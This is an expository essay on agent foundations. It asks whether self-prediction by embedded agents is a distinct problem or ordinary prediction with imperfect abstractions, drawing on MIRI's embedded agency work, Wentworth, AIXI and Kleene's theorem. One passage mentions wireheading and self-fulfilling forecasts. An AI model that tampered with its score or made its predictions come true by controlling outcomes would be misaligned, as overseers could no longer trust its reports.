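# Is Self-Modelling a Special Problem for Intelligent Agents, or Ordinary Prediction with Imperfect Abstractions?

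## What the disagreement is about

In computer science and decision theory, an agent is anything that predicts the results of its possible actions and uses those predictions to choose among them, whether it is a person, an animal, a robot or a piece of software. An agent's own future actions are part of the world's future, so an agent that predicts the world has to predict itself to some degree. Theorists call this self-modelling. They agree that no agent can do it perfectly, but disagree about whether the imperfection is the ordinary kind that comes with predicting anything large and complicated, or whether self-prediction has difficulties of its own.

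Suppose someone planning their week on Sunday has to decide whether to promise a colleague a draft by Friday. The promise is safe only if they will write on Thursday evening, after a long day of meetings. Like anyone else, they judge this from past experience rather than by working through the state of their own brain. They remember writing on perhaps one such evening in three, and this Thursday looks worse than most, so they put the chance at about 25 per cent. A weather forecaster estimates the chance of rain in much the same way, using pressure, wind and temperature at a limited number of points rather than tracking every molecule of air, and both will often be wrong.

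Unlike the clouds, however, the planner responds to the forecast. Having guessed that they won't write on Thursday evening, they may write on Wednesday instead, or arrange to meet the colleague in the library on Thursday at seven. The second choice makes the 25 per cent estimate that prompted it out of date. Any long plan depends on such guesses about one's own behaviour. According to *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an agent that plans far ahead needs a model of how it will act and some trust in the goals and reasoning of its later self.

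### World models and what they leave out

A *world model* is whatever an agent uses to predict what it will observe and what its actions will cause. The *self-model* is the part of the world model that represents the agent's own body, computation or behaviour. *Self-prediction* means forecasting one's own future outputs, choices or beliefs. An agent can have a self-model without doing any self-prediction. For example, a warehouse robot may accurately represent the length of its arm without ever forecasting its own choices. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), a mathematical paper from Google, uses "self-prediction" to mean an agent forecasting its own actions and its future perceptions together in one joint model.

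A world model is smaller than the world it models, so it relies on *abstraction*, a smaller description that discards information about a system but can still be used to answer some questions about it reliably. A physicist who keeps only the number of particles in a gas and their average energy can predict the pressure very precisely. An engineer treats a cluster of transistors as a logic gate and counts both 0.01 and 0.02 volts as zero, which works except when electrical noise makes the output wrong. A street map of New York is useful for estimating distances but not for finding potholes. The planner's rule of thumb that writing rarely gets done on Thursday evenings is also an abstraction. It leaves out nearly everything about a human brain, but it helps predict whether a draft will exist on Friday, though not what the first sentence will be.

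In learning theory, a learner's *hypothesis class* is the set of possible worlds or programs it can consider. In the standard Bayesian account, the learner gives each hypothesis a starting weight, called its prior probability. After each observation, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis assigned to that observation, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true world is in the class and has positive weight. Game theorists call this property a grain of truth. Meulemans and colleagues build on a classic theorem that, given a grain of truth, the learner's predictions converge on the true probabilities, even in a world that keeps changing.

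A small example shows what can happen without it. Suppose the class contains only two coins, one that lands heads 40 per cent of the time and one that does so 60 per cent of the time, while the real coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60 per cent coin by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Since heads and tails are equally likely, the odds drift up and down without settling. In a long enough run, the learner becomes almost certain of one coin, then of the other, and keeps switching forever. More data does not help, because the class does not include a fair coin.

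The learner still has a guarantee, but only relative to the hypotheses already in its class. If a hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/1,024, the learner's total prediction error, measured on the usual logarithmic scale, can exceed that hypothesis's error by at most ten bits, however long the run. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that even with this guarantee, the learner's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its estimates of hidden quantities may be poor, and its attempts to identify causes may fail.

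### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

Realizability is easy to assume for an agent that stands outside its world. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might be, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy, by contrast, lives inside the environment she is trying to steer. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store even one complete and accurate account of it. Her next choice is itself a fact about that environment. Her brain is made of the same material as everything else, so both she and the rest of the world can damage, copy or change it.

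Emmy is an *embedded agent*, meaning that she is a physical part of the environment she models and acts on. According to Demski and Garrabrant, an embedded agent has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and has parts that resemble those of its surroundings. They warn that these four features are entangled. For instance, an environment much larger than the agent has room for copies of it, which make it unclear where the agent's output channel is.

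Alexei's situation has an exact theory, which arguments about self-modelling constantly return to. Its first half is *Solomonoff induction*, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s. In this method, a universal computer, which can run any program, is fed one written by coin flips. A particular 10-bit program comes up with probability 1/1,024, and a particular 20-bit program with probability about one in a million. The prior probability of a string of data is the chance that such a random program's output begins with that string. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the formula as M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), where the sum runs over every program p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Short programs therefore count for far more than long ones, which gives Occam's razor a numerical form.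 The probability that a given bit comes next is the probability of the data with that bit added, divided by the probability of the data so far. No computer can calculate M(x) exactly, but a program can approximate it ever more closely from below.

Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003) describes AIXI, an agent that acts as well as predicts. In each cycle, AIXI acts and an unknown environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI considers every program that could be the environment and fits the history so far, and weights each by 2 to the power of minus its length. It then works out which action leads to the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will also take the best available action at every later step. This assumption is its only self-model. Hutter argues that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent, and says AIXI's main drawback is that it is uncomputable.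 He models agent and environment as separate machines that exchange symbols, each with working memory that the other cannot read. He calls AIXI "embedded" in its environment, but means only that the two exchange signals. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so it has no hypothesis in which something like itself is part of the world.

### The two views

The *ordinary-case view* holds that self-modelling is one instance of learning imperfect abstractions. John Wentworth's *Embedded Agency via Abstraction* (2019), the best-known statement of this view, claims that the problems of embedded agents "mostly reduce to problems of abstraction". On this view, any model smaller than what it represents has to leave things out. An agent's own workings are too detailed for it to model in full, but so are the weather and the economy, and agents get by with rough models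 of those. The field lacks a good general theory of which questions about a large system an agent can answer using a small model, and such a theory would cover the agent itself along with everything else. Wentworth offers this as an intuition and does not claim to prove it.

Others have come to the view by different routes. *World-models containing self-models*, a forum post signed Daniel, claims that any agent we could actually run should be able to learn a model of itself along with the rest of the world, so the problem is mostly limited to uncomputable ideals such as AIXI. Daniel was "by no means sure". A more recent essay on language models, *a case for llms as self predictors*, starts from theories that general intelligence and social skills evolved together in humans, and treats the ability to simulate oneself as something people needed in order to simulate one another.

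On the *special-problem view*, self-reference creates difficulties that better general abstraction would not remove. Demski and Garrabrant are usually cited for this view. They write that AIXI can teach us about agents that roughly carry out Bayesian updating over a roughly adequate hypothesis class, but that embedded agents must also solve problems "different in kind" from that one. Their strongest argument, in brief, concerns realizability, the assumption that the truth is in the learner's hypothesis class. This assumption may be unrealistic but is consistent when the learner studies something that ignores its predictions. When the predictions help to shape what is being predicted, the assumption can contradict itself, because the world turns out differently whichever prediction the learner settles on. Better abstraction cannot help in such cases because no accurate prediction exists. Meulemans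 and colleagues describe a related problem for two agents who are learning about each other. Adding the second agent's true strategy to the first agent's hypothesis class changes how the first agent acts. This changes the second agent's best reply, and the new reply may be missing from the enlarged class.

The two views are closer than they first appear. Demski and Garrabrant contrast AIXI's problem with the whole predicament of an embedded agent, and a large part of that predicament is being smaller than the world. Wentworth also thinks that existing theory fails for agents smaller than their world. In the same post, Wentworth describes a territory that reads the map and then falsifies it as the biggest barrier to a theory of embedded world models. The two sides disagree about how to overcome this barrier. Wentworth expects a finished theory of ordinary maps to yield the right treatment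 of maps that appear in their own territory. The special-problem view gives no reason to expect that, and some reason to think that a theory built on ordinary maps will have assumed away the hard part.

### Three senses of "special"

People who call self-modelling special may mean any of three things. The first is that it is *different in mathematical kind*, because some contradiction or impossibility applies to predicting oneself but not to predicting things in general, and no amount of memory, data or skill at abstraction would remove it. The second is that it is *harder in practice*, so that real agents predict themselves worse than they predict other things of similar complexity. This is an empirical question. The third is that it is *more dangerous when it goes wrong*, because a mistake about oneself does more damage than an equally large mistake about something else.

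A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who are both trying to win cannot both predict each other better than chance. Demski and Garrabrant treat this as a relative of the liar paradox ("This sentence is not true"), and it is as clear an example as any of a difference in kind. Yet the contradiction is easily removed if each player picks each move with probability one third. Long-range weather is extremely hard to predict in practice, but nobody considers forecasting errors paradoxical. A driver who feels sure of staying awake for another hour is making an ordinary statistical error, which checking the accident figures would correct, but the error can be fatal.

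Demski and Garrabrant write that in most cases they are not linking their puzzles directly to particular failures of AI systems. They worry more generally that developers who build powerful systems while relying on confused basic concepts of agency are in a bad position, whatever the particular failure turns out to be. They may well be right, but this is an argument about the value of understanding those concepts, and it would hold even if every puzzle about self-reference turned out to be ordinary.

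### The replacement test

One way to test whether a difficulty is specific to self-modelling is to have the agent predict another system as large and complex as itself, using the same memory, computing time and evidence. If the difficulty remains, it comes from the size or complexity of the thing predicted, and the ordinary-prediction view has described it correctly. If the difficulty disappears, self-reference caused it.

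If the planner instead predicts the behaviour of a brother who is equally tired on Thursdays and equally unreliable, the guess is about as rough as before, so the roughness is an ordinary prediction problem. The test must also specify in advance whether the brother hears the guess, because that determines whether it can affect what he does. A forecast sealed in an envelope has no more effect on him than a weather forecast has on the weather, but if the planner reads it out at breakfast, he may set out to prove it wrong. In Demski and Garrabrant's example of a paradoxical map, a cartographer tries to draw the final route of an unfinished road, while the construction crew looks at each draft and builds so as to falsify it. The problem arises in full there even though the crew and the cartographer are different people. It is harder to avoid when planners predict their own behaviour, because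 they can't easily hide the forecast from themselves.

The test needs two more conditions. The replacement should not be a copy of the agent, since an agent that learns its own decision also learns its copy's, so the replacement makes no real difference. The test must also allow for the possibility that the agent is easier to predict than a stranger of equal size. This is the case if the agent has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an equally capable outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

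The discussion beneath *World-models containing self-models* came close to the same idea. After a critic, Jessica, raised several objections, Daniel suggested that self-modelling was basically an application of learning to think about "big / self-like hypotheses". Jessica agreed, knowing of nothing specific that this description left out. But the phrase combines two properties that the test separates. An economy is big but not like the agent predicting it, so it raises the same problem if the problem comes from size, but not if it comes from self-likeness.

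## The argument that the self is one more thing to predict

Put together, the reasons that people give for the ordinary-case view make an argument with four premises:

1. An agent inside the world it predicts is smaller than that world, so its world model has to leave things out.
2. The agent is one part of that world among many others.
3. A general-purpose predictive learner forms abstractions of whatever affects its data, and the agent's own behaviour affects its data.
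4. Errors in self-prediction therefore come from the same sources as other errors, such as a shortage of data, memory or computing time, or a badly chosen abstraction.

If these premises hold, an agent that gets better at abstraction in general will also get better at predicting itself, and a separate theory of self-models is unnecessary. Critics accept a surprising amount of this argument, and their strongest objections are to the last premise.

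### Leaving things out

An agent that modelled its environment in every detail would have to model itself in the same detail, and MIRI points out that this self-model would be as big as the whole agent. In *Embedded Agency via Abstraction*, Wentworth allows one kind of exception, a world so symmetrical that a small description captures all of it, as with a wallpaper pattern. No small description could capture every atom in the streets of New York.

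A shortage of space does not always prevent an agent from holding a full description of its own program, but the description alone predicts very little. A *quine*, for example, is a program that prints its own complete source code. It uses one piece of text twice, once to produce the code and once to produce the quoted copy of that text inside the code. Wentworth similarly suggests that a map could contain a copy of itself by storing a pointer, much as a web page can link to itself. But if the person planning their week had a printout of the state of every neuron in their brain, they still wouldn't know whether they would write on Thursday evening. They would have to find some pattern in the printout or else work through it step by step, which would take until long after Thursday.

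A reader of MIRI's essay suggested that the agent could build a low-resolution simulation of its own behaviour, called "Approximate Self", and use it in its predictions. People seem to do something like this. When they rehearse a future conversation, the reader explained, they imagine themselves saying what a reasonable person might say. The reply was that such an agent has to reason approximately about the results of its own computations. It therefore faces *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about the result of a computation that is fully specified but needs too much time or computing power to run. Whether 8,633 is prime follows from the definition of a prime, but someone with two seconds to answer can only give odds. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for such odds, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows logically from what it knows.

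The reply is to accept the suggestion and specify what carrying it out would require. The requirement is not specific to the self, since the same uncertainty arises with prime numbers and a rival's chess program.

### One part of the world among others

Demski and Garrabrant agree with the second premise as far as it goes, holding that embedded agents must reason about themselves as just another physical system. But an agent also has to act. Wentworth points out that it must be able to ask what would happen if it dropped an apple on the table, even when it could inspect its own program and see that it won't. To carry out a plan, it also has to know which part of its map stands for its own computations, just as someone using a map of a crowded room has to know which figure is them to decide where to walk.

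A commenter who supported Daniel's post expected practical algorithms in which the agent "does not treat itself specially", but even this commenter made an exception for the correlation between the agent's decision and its output. A label for "me" adds almost no information. It is much harder to say what it means for an agent to suppose that it drops an apple when it is certain that it won't, and that question belongs to decision theory.

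One defence of the premise is that the physical world contains no self-reference. Causes lead to effects, and a brain is part of that process. Self-reference appears only when someone compresses the process into a model small enough to store, because a model of a world that contains the modeller has to represent the model itself. If this is right, self-reference is a by-product of abstraction, which would be a good reason to study abstraction first.

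### Why a learner comes to model itself

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes how self-models could arise without anyone designing them. On his account, the brain runs a learning algorithm that builds models to predict sensory data. The same algorithm learns to predict when its own concepts will become active. For example, a baby who often sees cars forms a concept of a car, and later learns to expect cars when it sees a street.

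If the baby could only watch, every such regularity would concern the outside world. But people who can act also think about cars when none is in sight, perhaps because they have just thought of going for a drive or because cars make them anxious. The algorithm can't predict those thoughts from anything on the street, so it has to model what is going on in the person's head. Byrnes concludes that any system with a generic predictive learner and actions of its own, including shifts of attention, is automatically pushed to model its body and its own algorithm.

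Some philosophers of mind reach a similar conclusion from the theory of *predictive processing*, which holds that the brain's main function is to reduce the gap between predicted and actual sensations. According to iCog's *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing*, this requires the brain to model the causes of its sensations, and the agent is one of those causes. For example, when you turn your head, the visual scene slides sideways, and a predictor with no model of the neck would fail to predict this.

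Asked whether invertebrates have self-models, Byrnes answered that many presumably have predictive learning and so an incentive to form them, but that a learner may not capture a pattern even when it has an incentive to do so. A self-model can also be wrong, like any other intuitive model. When the moon seems to follow someone walking at night, their intuitive model has placed it at the wrong distance from the Earth. Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone's intuitive models of their own awareness and will are inaccurate in this same ordinary way, and that nearly everyone overrates them. This fits the view that self-modelling is ordinary prediction, although a belief about one's own will is much harder to check than the distance to the moon.

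### A robot that never learns it will be stuck

Some predictive learners do fail to model themselves, because of how their designers built them. Daniel's main example in *World-models containing self-models* concerns *model-based reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to predict the next state of the world and the next reward from the present state and its own action. To plan, it builds a tree of possible action sequences, adds up the predicted rewards along each branch and follows the branch with the highest total. In the example, one action brings a fairly high reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the episode, and the system never learns that the action has this effect. The example also appears in an earlier version of the post, *AI and self-modeling* (2016).

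Suppose, for example, that an episode lasts ten steps. At each step, a robot can press a button for 1 point or do nothing for 0 points. At the first step only, it can instead pull a lever for 4 points. Pulling the lever turns on a red lamp and locks the robot's controls, so that it does nothing for the remaining nine steps, whatever it decides. The robot's best plan is to press the button at all ten steps, for 10 points.

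In training, the robot tries both opening moves many times. Its model correctly learns that pulling the lever earns 4 points and turns on the lamp, and that doing nothing while the lamp is on earns 0. The robot has never managed to press the button while the lamp is on, so the model has no data on that case. It extrapolates from thousands of presses with the lamp off and predicts the usual 1 point. The tree search then compares ten presses, worth 10 points, with the lever followed by nine presses, apparently worth 4 + 9 = 13, so the robot pulls the lever and scores 4.

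More training of the same kind does not help, because each new episode with the lever adds evidence about doing nothing, and the model's predictions about doing nothing were already correct. The mistake is in the search, which treats every action as available at every step.

Daniel's fix is to add a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone. This model is not given the robot's action, so it has to learn what the robot tends to do. Suppose the state includes the running score. When the lamp is on, the score never changes, so the second model predicts no more points. When the lamp is off, it predicts what the robot has usually earned, say 6 points over nine steps, because the robot spent a third of its training steps trying inaction. To judge an opening move, the robot now uses the first model for that move and the second for everything afterwards. The predicted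 total is 4 + 0 = 4 for the lever and 1 + 6 = 7 for the button, so the robot presses the button.

| Opening move | Total predicted by the original search | Total predicted after the repair | Points the repaired robot would score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Button | 10 | 7 | 10 |

After pressing the button, the robot scores 10 rather than 7, because it makes a similar comparison at each later step and pressing always has the higher value. As these better episodes enter the data, the prediction rises towards 10. Daniel notes that once the self-model is good enough, the procedure amounts to a tree search again. The robot could still get stuck after a poor start. If it had earned only 2 points over those nine steps in training, it would value the button at 3 and the lever at 4. It would then pull the lever and, unless it sometimes experimented, never find out that it could do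 better.

The earlier version of the post adds that *model-free* learners, which do not predict future states, should do fine, though Daniel wanted to know more. Such a learner estimates the total reward that follows each action in each state. Its estimate for the lever would settle at 4, and it would soon prefer the button.

In the replacement test, the lever instead locks the controls of a second robot that earns points for the same team. The original model needs no repair, because the second robot's behaviour is part of how the state changes, and the model soon learns that a lit lamp means no more points from that robot. So the mistake does depend on whose controls lock, but only because the designer made the learner's own actions free inputs and left the learner to discover how everything else behaves. Treating the agent as special caused the mistake, which went away when the learner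 modelled its own behaviour as it would anyone else's.

### Taylor's objections

Jessica Taylor, the critic in the discussion beneath the post, thought that this repair avoided modelling the agent. The second model learns that the score stays flat when the lamp is on, but it doesn't represent the program that runs the robot. Taylor said that this is not a bad way to make some predictions, but it does not produce an integrated world model. If some property of the agent's source code affects the outcome, the agent cannot work out that effect before that part of the code runs.

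Suppose a bug will freeze the robot when its step counter passes one million. Until then, the robot behaves exactly like one without the bug, so a model built from past states will predict that it will keep working normally. An agent that could read and reason about its own code might find the bug before the robot freezes.

Daniel replied that the proposal was to learn a world model that contained an approximate or exact model of the agent. Taylor answered that neither model in the example reasons about the agent's source code to predict the next state. Taylor was right about the example, but the objection also applies to other machines. A model built from past behaviour would also miss the bug in the second robot, which an agent might find if it could read that robot's code.

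Taylor also doubted that making an agent finite would be enough to put it in its own hypothesis class. A naive finite version of Solomonoff induction still can't include itself among its hypotheses, because it takes far longer to run than any program it considers. Daniel's intuition was that a finite system, given enough evidence, should eventually be able to reach any computable hypothesis, including ever more precise models of itself, but conceded that it would need "logical uncertainty or other magic" to evaluate them.

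Their remaining disagreement was about *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. When any definite answer would make itself false, the oracle answers at random. Daniel thought reflective oracles had largely solved the problem for ideal agents such as AIXI. Taylor agreed that they solve much of it, but saw no obvious equivalent for agents with limited computing power. A weak agent with a reflective oracle can look up the probabilities of a much smarter agent's actions, which no real agent can do. Daniel replied that in self-modelling the predictor only has to predict something as smart as itself.

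They eventually agreed that self-modelling is a matter of reasoning about "big / self-like hypotheses", and this agreement rested on a shared view of where the remaining problems come from. Daniel traced them to logical uncertainty and *Vingean reflection*, which is reasoning about a reasoner whose thinking one cannot fully work through, and called the two sides of the same coin.

Their agreement supports the ordinary-case view of where the difficulty lies, but makes the difficulty look harder to overcome. Daniel came to agree that computable agents would need a kind of reasoning that neither of them had a theory of. Taylor accepted that a system might reason this way without anyone understanding why it worked, but saw some signs that naive solutions would fail.

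### Wentworth's reduction

Wentworth asks what a theory of abstraction would have to do, starting with tasks that do not involve the self. Given a map, or the procedure that produced it, the theory should let us identify which questions we can answer using the map. It should also let us translate questions about the world into questions about the map. "How far is Times Square from the Met?" becomes a question about the distance between two symbols and the scale. Given a world, the theory should let us identify which questions we could answer with a much smaller map. Things with bark and branches usually have leaves as well, so a short entry for "tree" covers many individual trees. Finally, the theory should explain how to use several maps together, as builders do when they consult a street map and a map of the water mains before digging.

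Wentworth introduces the self gradually. To choose actions, an agent needs a causal map on which it can find its own computations. To improve itself, it needs a map of its whole map-making process, which Wentworth calls the same kind of problem "on hard mode". An agent that replaces its map with a better one has to carry its goals over, and may find that some of them never corresponded to anything in the world. If parts of the agent have their own goals, the map cannot treat the agent as a black box. Wentworth leaves some problems out of the reduction, such as how an agent could speed up its own code without changing what the code does, but expects most of these to be easier.

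Sometimes the world reacts to a map, as when drivers follow a traffic map to an empty road and fill it. Wentworth suggests that the map-maker could then randomise, as in rock-paper-scissors. But the goal of a map is less clear than the goal of that game. The map-maker might aim for the smallest average error, the smallest worst-case error, or accuracy on whichever questions matter most.

Wentworth looks to ordinary maps for the answer on the grounds that the rules for self-referential maps should follow from what makes any map reliable. A theory of ordinary maps should also describe how map-making works in general, and a map of a world that contains map-makers must be able to recognise them. But Wentworth does not work out the rules for any self-referential map.

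### Becoming easier to predict

In a follow-up, *Cartographic Processes*, Wentworth treats map-making as a causal process and allows the territory to include the map itself. In a digital thermometer, the air temperature causes the reading. Wentworth observes that a thermostat has the same structure with the roles reversed, since someone sets it to 20 degrees and the heater brings the room to that temperature.

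People can make their self-models accurate by changing their behaviour to fit them, much as a thermostat brings a room to its set temperature. Hohwy and Michael (2017), in *Why should any body have a self?*, ask how a self-model can be accurate if it represents itself. They answer that people learn from infancy to use models of agents to understand others, and bring their own behaviour into line with those models. This creates a feedback loop in which the self-model becomes accurate partly because the person comes to fit it. For instance, someone who thinks of themselves as punctual may set two alarms to make sure they are on time.

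*Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024) reports a related effect in neural networks. Networks given the extra task of predicting themselves became less complex, and the effect grew as the task got more weight in training. The researchers conclude that self-modelling restructures a network as well as teaching it to predict itself, and suggest that this may make the network easier for others to model. Learning to predict the weather does not make the weather simpler, so this result counts against treating the self as just another object. But self-reference may not be the reason, because training changed the predictor and its target together. If researchers trained one network to predict another while also rewarding the second for being predictable, the second might well become simpler too.

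In a reply to Wentworth beneath the original post, Demski raises a problem with this way of becoming accurate. Much of a map's usefulness comes from its effects on the world, so an agent has to choose its map with those effects in mind or risk a catastrophic self-fulfilling prophecy. It probably can't just use the standard of accuracy that works for ordinary maps. Demski compares the danger to *wireheading*, in which an agent gets a high score by tampering with whatever produces it, and refers to work on the issue by the philosopher Hilary Greaves.

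Suppose the person planning their week cared only about forecasting Thursday evening accurately. They could forecast a zero per cent chance of writing and then stay on the sofa, which would make the forecast perfect but leave them with no draft. Weather forecasters cannot do this because they cannot stop the rain, but a manager who controlled a colleague's evenings could. The problem therefore comes from having power over the thing one predicts, and people nearly always have that power over themselves.

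### Two kinds of probability

Demski was more worried that a theory of ordinary maps would start from the wrong idea of what a belief is. In ordinary cases, a theorist can treat statements as basically true or false, and use probabilities to express uncertainty about which. Paradoxes of self-reference may call for a different logic. Reflective oracles avoid these paradoxes by using probability, but Demski suspected that those probabilities don't express ordinary uncertainty.

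If a coin is hidden under a cup, a 50 per cent forecast of heads expresses ignorance, which you could remove by lifting the cup. Suppose instead that someone will read your forecast and then place the coin to prove you wrong. Then 50 per cent is the only forecast that does not favour the wrong side, and you are uncertain because the outcome depends on your belief. A theorist who studied only hidden coins could use one concept of uncertainty for both cases without noticing the difference.

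Demski was warning about this sort of mistake in saying that "tempting simplifications" are available when self-reference is absent. Demski did not rule out Wentworth's approach. Someone who paid very close attention to ordinary cases might find the right concept, but self-referential cases add constraints that provide more guidance.

Wentworth thought this worry pointed to the right problem, but was more confident that the answer would look like probability, under some new interpretation that covered both cases. As a hint, Wentworth offered a puzzle with no explicit self-reference. Someone rolls two dice, looks at them, and then tries to forget their sum while keeping as much other information as possible. If the dice show 3 and 5, erasing the number 8 from memory is not enough, because the person can still add 3 and 5.

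Another reader suggested choosing a random pair for each of the other ten possible sums and storing all eleven pairs without recording which was real. Wentworth agreed, adding that each pair should have the probability its sum had before the roll. The memory then contains no information about the sum but still rules out 25 of the 36 possible rolls. So the best way to discard this information is to randomise one's own beliefs, even though nothing in the world reacts to them. Wentworth took this as a sign that a theory of discarding information would lead to the key ideas even before it dealt with self-reference.

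Demski offered two precedents for that hope. *Logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them with more computing time, turned out to handle self-reference well once it had the other properties its designers wanted. The philosopher Hartry Field began with the paradox of the heap, which asks how many grains of sand one can remove before a heap stops being a heap. His logic of vagueness led to a theory of truth for sentences that refer to themselves. But Demski added that logical induction required leaving the Bayesian framework, and that Field's theory required giving up classical logic and the usual intuitions about how a map relates to its territory.

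## Limits of size and computing time

The simplest reason for treating self-modelling as special is that an agent has no room for a full model of itself. Demski and Garrabrant write, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." This is false of descriptions, since a computer program can contain a full description of itself. It is much closer to the truth if it means that an agent can't work out what it will do, but then the same limit applies to predicting anything that takes as much computing as the agent does.

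### How a program can hold its own text

The quine's trick of using one piece of text twice also works in English:

> Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes the whole line, including the quotation. The quoted half describes the unquoted half. The line doesn't need to describe the quotation itself, because the writer can rebuild it by adding quotation marks. A program of a million characters that carries a quoted copy of its own code in this way grows to only about two million.

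In 1938 the American logician Stephen Kleene published the second recursion theorem, the general result behind this trick. According to *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013), his proof in essence constructed a self-reproducing program. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) restates the theorem as follows. Let f be any computable procedure that turns the text of each program into the text of some program. Then some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does.

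The theorem gives a program access to its own text. For any task that a program can carry out on a text, such as counting its letters, let f(x) be a program that carries out the task on the text x. The theorem supplies a program e that behaves like f(e), so e counts the letters in its own text. If the task is printing, e is a quine, a program that prints its own text. If the task is building a machine from a description, the result is the self-reproducing automaton of the mathematician John von Neumann.

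*The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type* (2018), which uses Kleene's technique to design a set of tiles that simulates itself, explains why a programmer doesn't have to finish such a program before writing the part that refers to it. The programmer can write instructions for using the full text before knowing what that text will be, just as an editor can type "count the words on this page" on a page that is still half empty.

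The kind of pointer Wentworth suggested uses even fewer resources, because an agent that can read its own memory can look up only the parts of its code relevant to a question. For example, to predict what it will do when its battery runs low, it can read just the few lines that deal with low batteries.

The slogan about heads is true of a narrower case. Besides its code, a running agent has a working memory that changes at every step, and it can't fit a complete record of that memory into only part of it. Suppose an agent has 10 bits of memory and uses 8 of them to record the state of all 10. The memory has 1,024 possible states but the record has only 256, so some different memory states must share a record, whatever method of compression the agent uses. An 8-bit record of another agent's 10-bit memory has the same limit, so the limit doesn't depend on whose memory is recorded.

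### Inside the world, but not necessarily smaller

Programs that contain their own text also cast doubt on the inference that anything inside the world must be smaller than the world. A forum post summarised the embedded-agency research with the claim that an agent can't contain an exact model of the world because it is inside the world and therefore smaller. A commenter objected that being inside the world doesn't imply being smaller. An exact description of a world is any expression that behaves as the world does, and expressions that behave identically can differ enormously in length.

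The commenter's example used two programs, A and A′, which have different texts but always do the same thing. The agent thinks of itself as A. The world is a program W that contains A′ in the agent's place. W contains A′ and more besides, so A′ can't contain all of W, but A can. For example, A′ might be 1,000 characters long, W 5,000 and A 7,000. The agent then has an exact model of the world it lives in, and it is unclear what it would mean to call either the agent or the world smaller.

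The post's author replied that the sentence was only a brief summary of the approach's claims. The commenter accepted that the original essay's qualification, "in every detail", was somewhat useful, but thought that researchers could probably study all the puzzles about self-reference in worlds that are finite programs, without giving up realizability. If so, being too small for the world and having to refer to oneself are separate problems, even though real agents have both.

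A physical agent can't devote an atom of memory to every atom in the universe, but it might not need to if the universe follows short laws from a simple beginning. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is smaller than its world and knows the true physics and the initial conditions, but can work out the consequences only very roughly. It therefore can't tell what will happen next week, even though its world model is right.

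### From the text to the behaviour

An agent can sometimes predict its future behaviour from its code without running it, but no such shortcut works for every program. For example, if the next instruction is to wait until someone presses a key, and everyone has gone home, the program will do nothing all night.

The physicist Seth Lloyd argues in *A Turing test for free will* (2013) that predicting the result of one's own decision process is, in general, strictly harder than going through the process. His proof concerns "deciders", programs that take a problem and answer yes or no. As *Free agency and determinism* (2021) recounts, Lloyd gives the deciders a time limit, T, which makes their decisions computable, because a predictor can run the decider for that long and look at the answer. Lloyd shows that any prediction method that works for all deciders must sometimes take longer than T.

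To sketch the proof, suppose that some method always gave the right answer with a little time to spare. A programmer could then write a decider that obtains its own text, as Kleene's theorem allows, runs the method on that text and gives the opposite answer. This decider would finish before the limit and the method would be wrong about it, so no such method can exist. The argument works only because the decider has a complete description of itself.

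Lloyd's theorem concerns prediction methods that must never fail, and it limits an outside observer who wants such a method as much as it limits the decider. Lloyd concludes that deciders can't know their decisions in advance without in effect simulating the whole process, which is too strong as a statement about every decision. A person who has ordered black coffee every morning for ten years can predict tomorrow's order without simulating anything.

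### A millisecond to predict twelve days

A learner takes far longer to run than any program it considers, and Taylor gave a formula for this in the discussion beneath *World-models containing self-models*. If a learner treats every program of up to l bits as a hypothesis and runs each one for up to t steps, it needs about 2^l × t steps, because there are roughly 2^l such programs. Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, has the same running time in each cycle for the same reason. A hypothesis that describes a world containing the learner therefore has at most t steps to model a computation that takes about 2^l × t steps.

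Let l be 30 and t be one million. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, the learner needs about 10^15 steps. On a computer that performs a billion steps per second, the learner runs for about twelve days. Each hypothesis runs for only a millisecond, so a hypothesis about the learner has to predict the result of twelve days of computation in that time.

| Longest hypothesis (l) | Steps per hypothesis (t) | Steps for the whole learner | Learner's steps divided by hypothesis's steps |
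|---|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | 1 million | about 10^15 | about 10^9 |
| 30 bits | 1 billion | about 10^18 | about 10^9 |
| 40 bits | 1 million | about 10^18 | about 10^12 |
| 1,000 bits | 1 million | about 10^307 | about 10^301 |

Giving each hypothesis more time doesn't change the ratio of the learner's running time to a hypothesis's, and allowing longer hypotheses increases it. Yet the length limit must be fairly high for the hypotheses to include the learner's own program. "Run every program up to this length for this many steps" takes only a few lines of code, perhaps 1,000 bits. If the limit l is 1,000 bits, the learner's program is short enough to be a hypothesis, but the learner takes about 10^301 times as long to run as any hypothesis does.

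These enormous ratios come from the brute-force design. A learner that compared only five hypotheses would take about five times as long as each of them. Any learner that runs several hypotheses and then chooses between them still takes longer than any one of them alone.

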